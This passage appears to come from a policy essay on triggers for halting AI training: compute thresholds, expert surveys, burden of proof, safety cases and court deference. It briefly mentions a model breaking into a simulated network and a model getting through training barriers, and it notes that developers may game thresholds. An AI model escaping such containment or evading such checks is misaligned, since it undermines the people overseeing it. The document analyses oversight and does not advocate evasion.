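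A limit on computation becomes outdated as training methods improve. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of capability halves every year. After three years, a model just under a limit of 10²⁵ operations would be as capable as one that had needed 8 × 10²⁵ when regulators wrote the rule. Developers may also design models to stay under the limit. Respondents agreed that thresholds are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

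Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose monitoring research progress for early warnings of major developments in AI. Experts would list milestones on the way to such a development and draw an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first would help with the second. Milestones with arrows to many others would serve as the warnings, like the canaries that miners used to detect bad air, and give the public time to debate what to do before the development arrived. Experts would answer only questions close to their own work. For example, machine-learning researchers would describe the limits of the methods they use every day.

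This gives experts and the public sensible tasks, but the warning comes only if progress follows a path the experts drew. Pachocki admitted that OpenAI did not know where earlier abilities would appear, which suggests that the experts would leave out some important paths.

### What experts want a trigger to do

Schuett and colleagues also asked in their survey what should happen when a model crosses different kinds of threshold. Their capability thresholds take into account the protections around a model, while their red lines mark capabilities that are unacceptable regardless of the protections.

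| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| A company should pause development and deployment if a model crosses a red line | 1.27 |
| A company should prepare a safety case if a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.97 |
| A company should pause if a model exceeds a capability threshold and adequate protections are impossible | 0.83 |
| Capability thresholds should help to determine whether development pauses | 0.50 |
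| An estimate of risk should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |

The experts were much more willing to halt because of a capability than to base the decision automatically on an estimated probability. Their neutral score on the strict rule came mainly from doubts about current methods of estimating risk. Those doubts apply to the *C*/*H* rule too, since it needs an estimate of *p*.

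Red lines may be easier to agree on before anyone has to apply them. In 2024, Western and Chinese scientists proposed one that would forbid any AI system able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. A panel would have to decide whether GPT-6.2 Astra crossed that line when it broke into AISI's simulated network, which had no security staff.

The survey is a limited guide to expert opinion. Only about 115 to 118 people answered the questions on what companies should do, and their answers are two years old. The survey also did not ask directly whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have made them seem more desirable to respondents.

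### Who has to prove what

A rule can settle an undecided case by fixing in advance which party loses. In the invented example, suppose a party proves its claim only if all five experts' estimates are on the same side of the 0.5 per cent threshold.

| Experts' estimates | The panel must prove danger | The developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| All above 0.5% | Halt | Halt |
| On both sides of 0.5% | Continue | Halt |
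| All below 0.5% | Continue | Continue |

The five estimates in the example fall on both sides of the threshold, so the same evidence leads to opposite rulings depending on who has the burden of proof. A single sceptic is enough to keep training going if the panel has to prove danger, and one worried expert is enough to stop it if the developer has to prove safety. The choice of experts can therefore decide the case too. The burden of proof makes no difference when the experts agree.

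Requiring every expert to agree is a very strict standard, and lawmakers could choose a weaker one. As Field puts it, "facts are not negotiable, but presumptions are". The choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as in Rudner's argument.

Price places the burden of proof on people who dismiss catastrophic risks. Criminal courts place it on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a serious mistake. Price thinks wrongly ignoring an existential risk is worse than wrongly worrying about it, so anyone who dismisses the worry needs a very strong case. The argument is less one-sided when applied to a halt, since a needless halt does much more harm than needless worry.

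A developer that has to prove safety would normally submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators already require safety cases for aircraft, medical devices and military software. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily accepted a similar burden when they tightened protections because they could not rule out a dangerous capability.

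The stated use matters a great deal for an unfinished model. A developer probably could not show that the finished model will be safe to release. It might be able to show that training can safely continue for two more weeks. The argument could have four parts:

1. Well-tuned forecasts predict only a small improvement over the last checkpoint in that time.
2. Testers gave the last checkpoint more help than an attacker would have, and it still fell well short of the halt trigger.
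3. The model has no access to outside systems during training, and security staff have tested the barriers.
4. Training will stop after two weeks until testers have examined the next checkpoint.

Experts can check most of this with the methods they have. The panel would still have to decide how small an improvement must be and how much testing is enough. The case would also fail if the model gained an important skill between checkpoints and got through the barriers, or if the danger came from something nobody had included in the argument.

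A developer also has an interest in a favourable conclusion. In the survey, the statement that companies might play down risks to stay within thresholds scored 1.44. Respondents showed more support for having accredited outside organisations check whether a model exceeds a threshold (1.28) than for leaving this to the companies (0.79).

### What courts do with uncertain predictions

A developer that had to stop training might sue, and the judges would know less about AI than the panel. American judges faced a similar problem in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc*, a 1983 Supreme Court case about nuclear waste. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that long-lived waste would release nothing into the environment once it was sealed in a salt deposit deep underground. The commission admitted that this was uncertain,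 because water might enter the deposit and carry radioactive material out. An appeals court rejected the rule because it prevented this uncertainty from affecting licensing decisions.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. It noted that the commission had made the assumption for a limited purpose and had balanced it with a pessimistic one, that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before anyone sealed the site. The commission was also making predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential". The commission had disclosed the uncertainties and explained why it thought they should not change a licensing decision. The Court left it to Congress, the agencies, the states and ultimately the public to decide whether to rely on nuclear power at all.

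In this case the court deferred to an optimistic prediction. The precedent could therefore help an agency that allowed training to continue as much as one that halted it. A 1980 Supreme Court opinion, which Field quotes, also allowed agencies to make conservative assumptions about cancer, "risking error on the side of overprotection", if a body of reputable scientific thought supported those assumptions.

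Judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. *Chevron* (1984) required them to, but the Court overruled it in *Loper Bright* in 2024 (Zeeh 2026). Judges would now decide for themselves whether a law against "unacceptable risk" lets an agency halt training on a forecast alone. If they found that it did, they could still defer to the agency on the forecast itself.

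In May 2025 the Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) strengthened courts' deference to agencies in environmental cases. The dispute concerned an 88-mile railway and its 3,600-page environmental report. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Court called deference the "bedrock principle" of review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which also governed the 1983 nuclear waste case. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) argues that the new ruling goes further than the 1983 one because it extends deference to almost every choice an agency makes under that law, such as which alternatives to study and in how much detail.

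An agency could not count on the same treatment from judges if it ordered a halt. The environmental law requires agencies to consider a project's consequences but not to reach a particular decision, while an order to stop training would directly restrict a company. Judges might examine such an order more closely, even if they accepted the prediction behind it.

### Waiting for scientists to agree

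Some proposals would make scientific agreement a condition of further development. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last at least until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it.

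This condition puts the burden of proof on those who claim the technology is safe, and it sets a high standard. In the invented example, the estimates of nearly all five experts would have to fall below the threshold. If evidence cannot bring the experts to agree, a ban that sounds temporary could last indefinitely. Supporters might welcome this, on the view that nobody should build a technology this powerful without knowing that it is safe. That view is a judgement about acceptable risk, not a scientific finding. The statement also does not name a body to decide when a consensus exists, so governments would need to agree on one before the condition could work.

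The United Nations has given scientists a more limited role. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members are to summarise research on AI's opportunities and risks each year. Their reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, so the panel cannot order a halt. It could do some of what Kantrowitz wanted from his court by publishing what researchers agree on and where they lack evidence.

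Governments could still read the same report and reach opposite decisions. In the same volume as Weinberg's 1986 essay, Ronald Bayer examines the American limit on lead in workplace air, where scientists interpreted incomplete data differently, apparently because of their values. Bayer concluded that when the data behind a standard are inconclusive, the outcome depends on how politics resolves competing claims about fairness.
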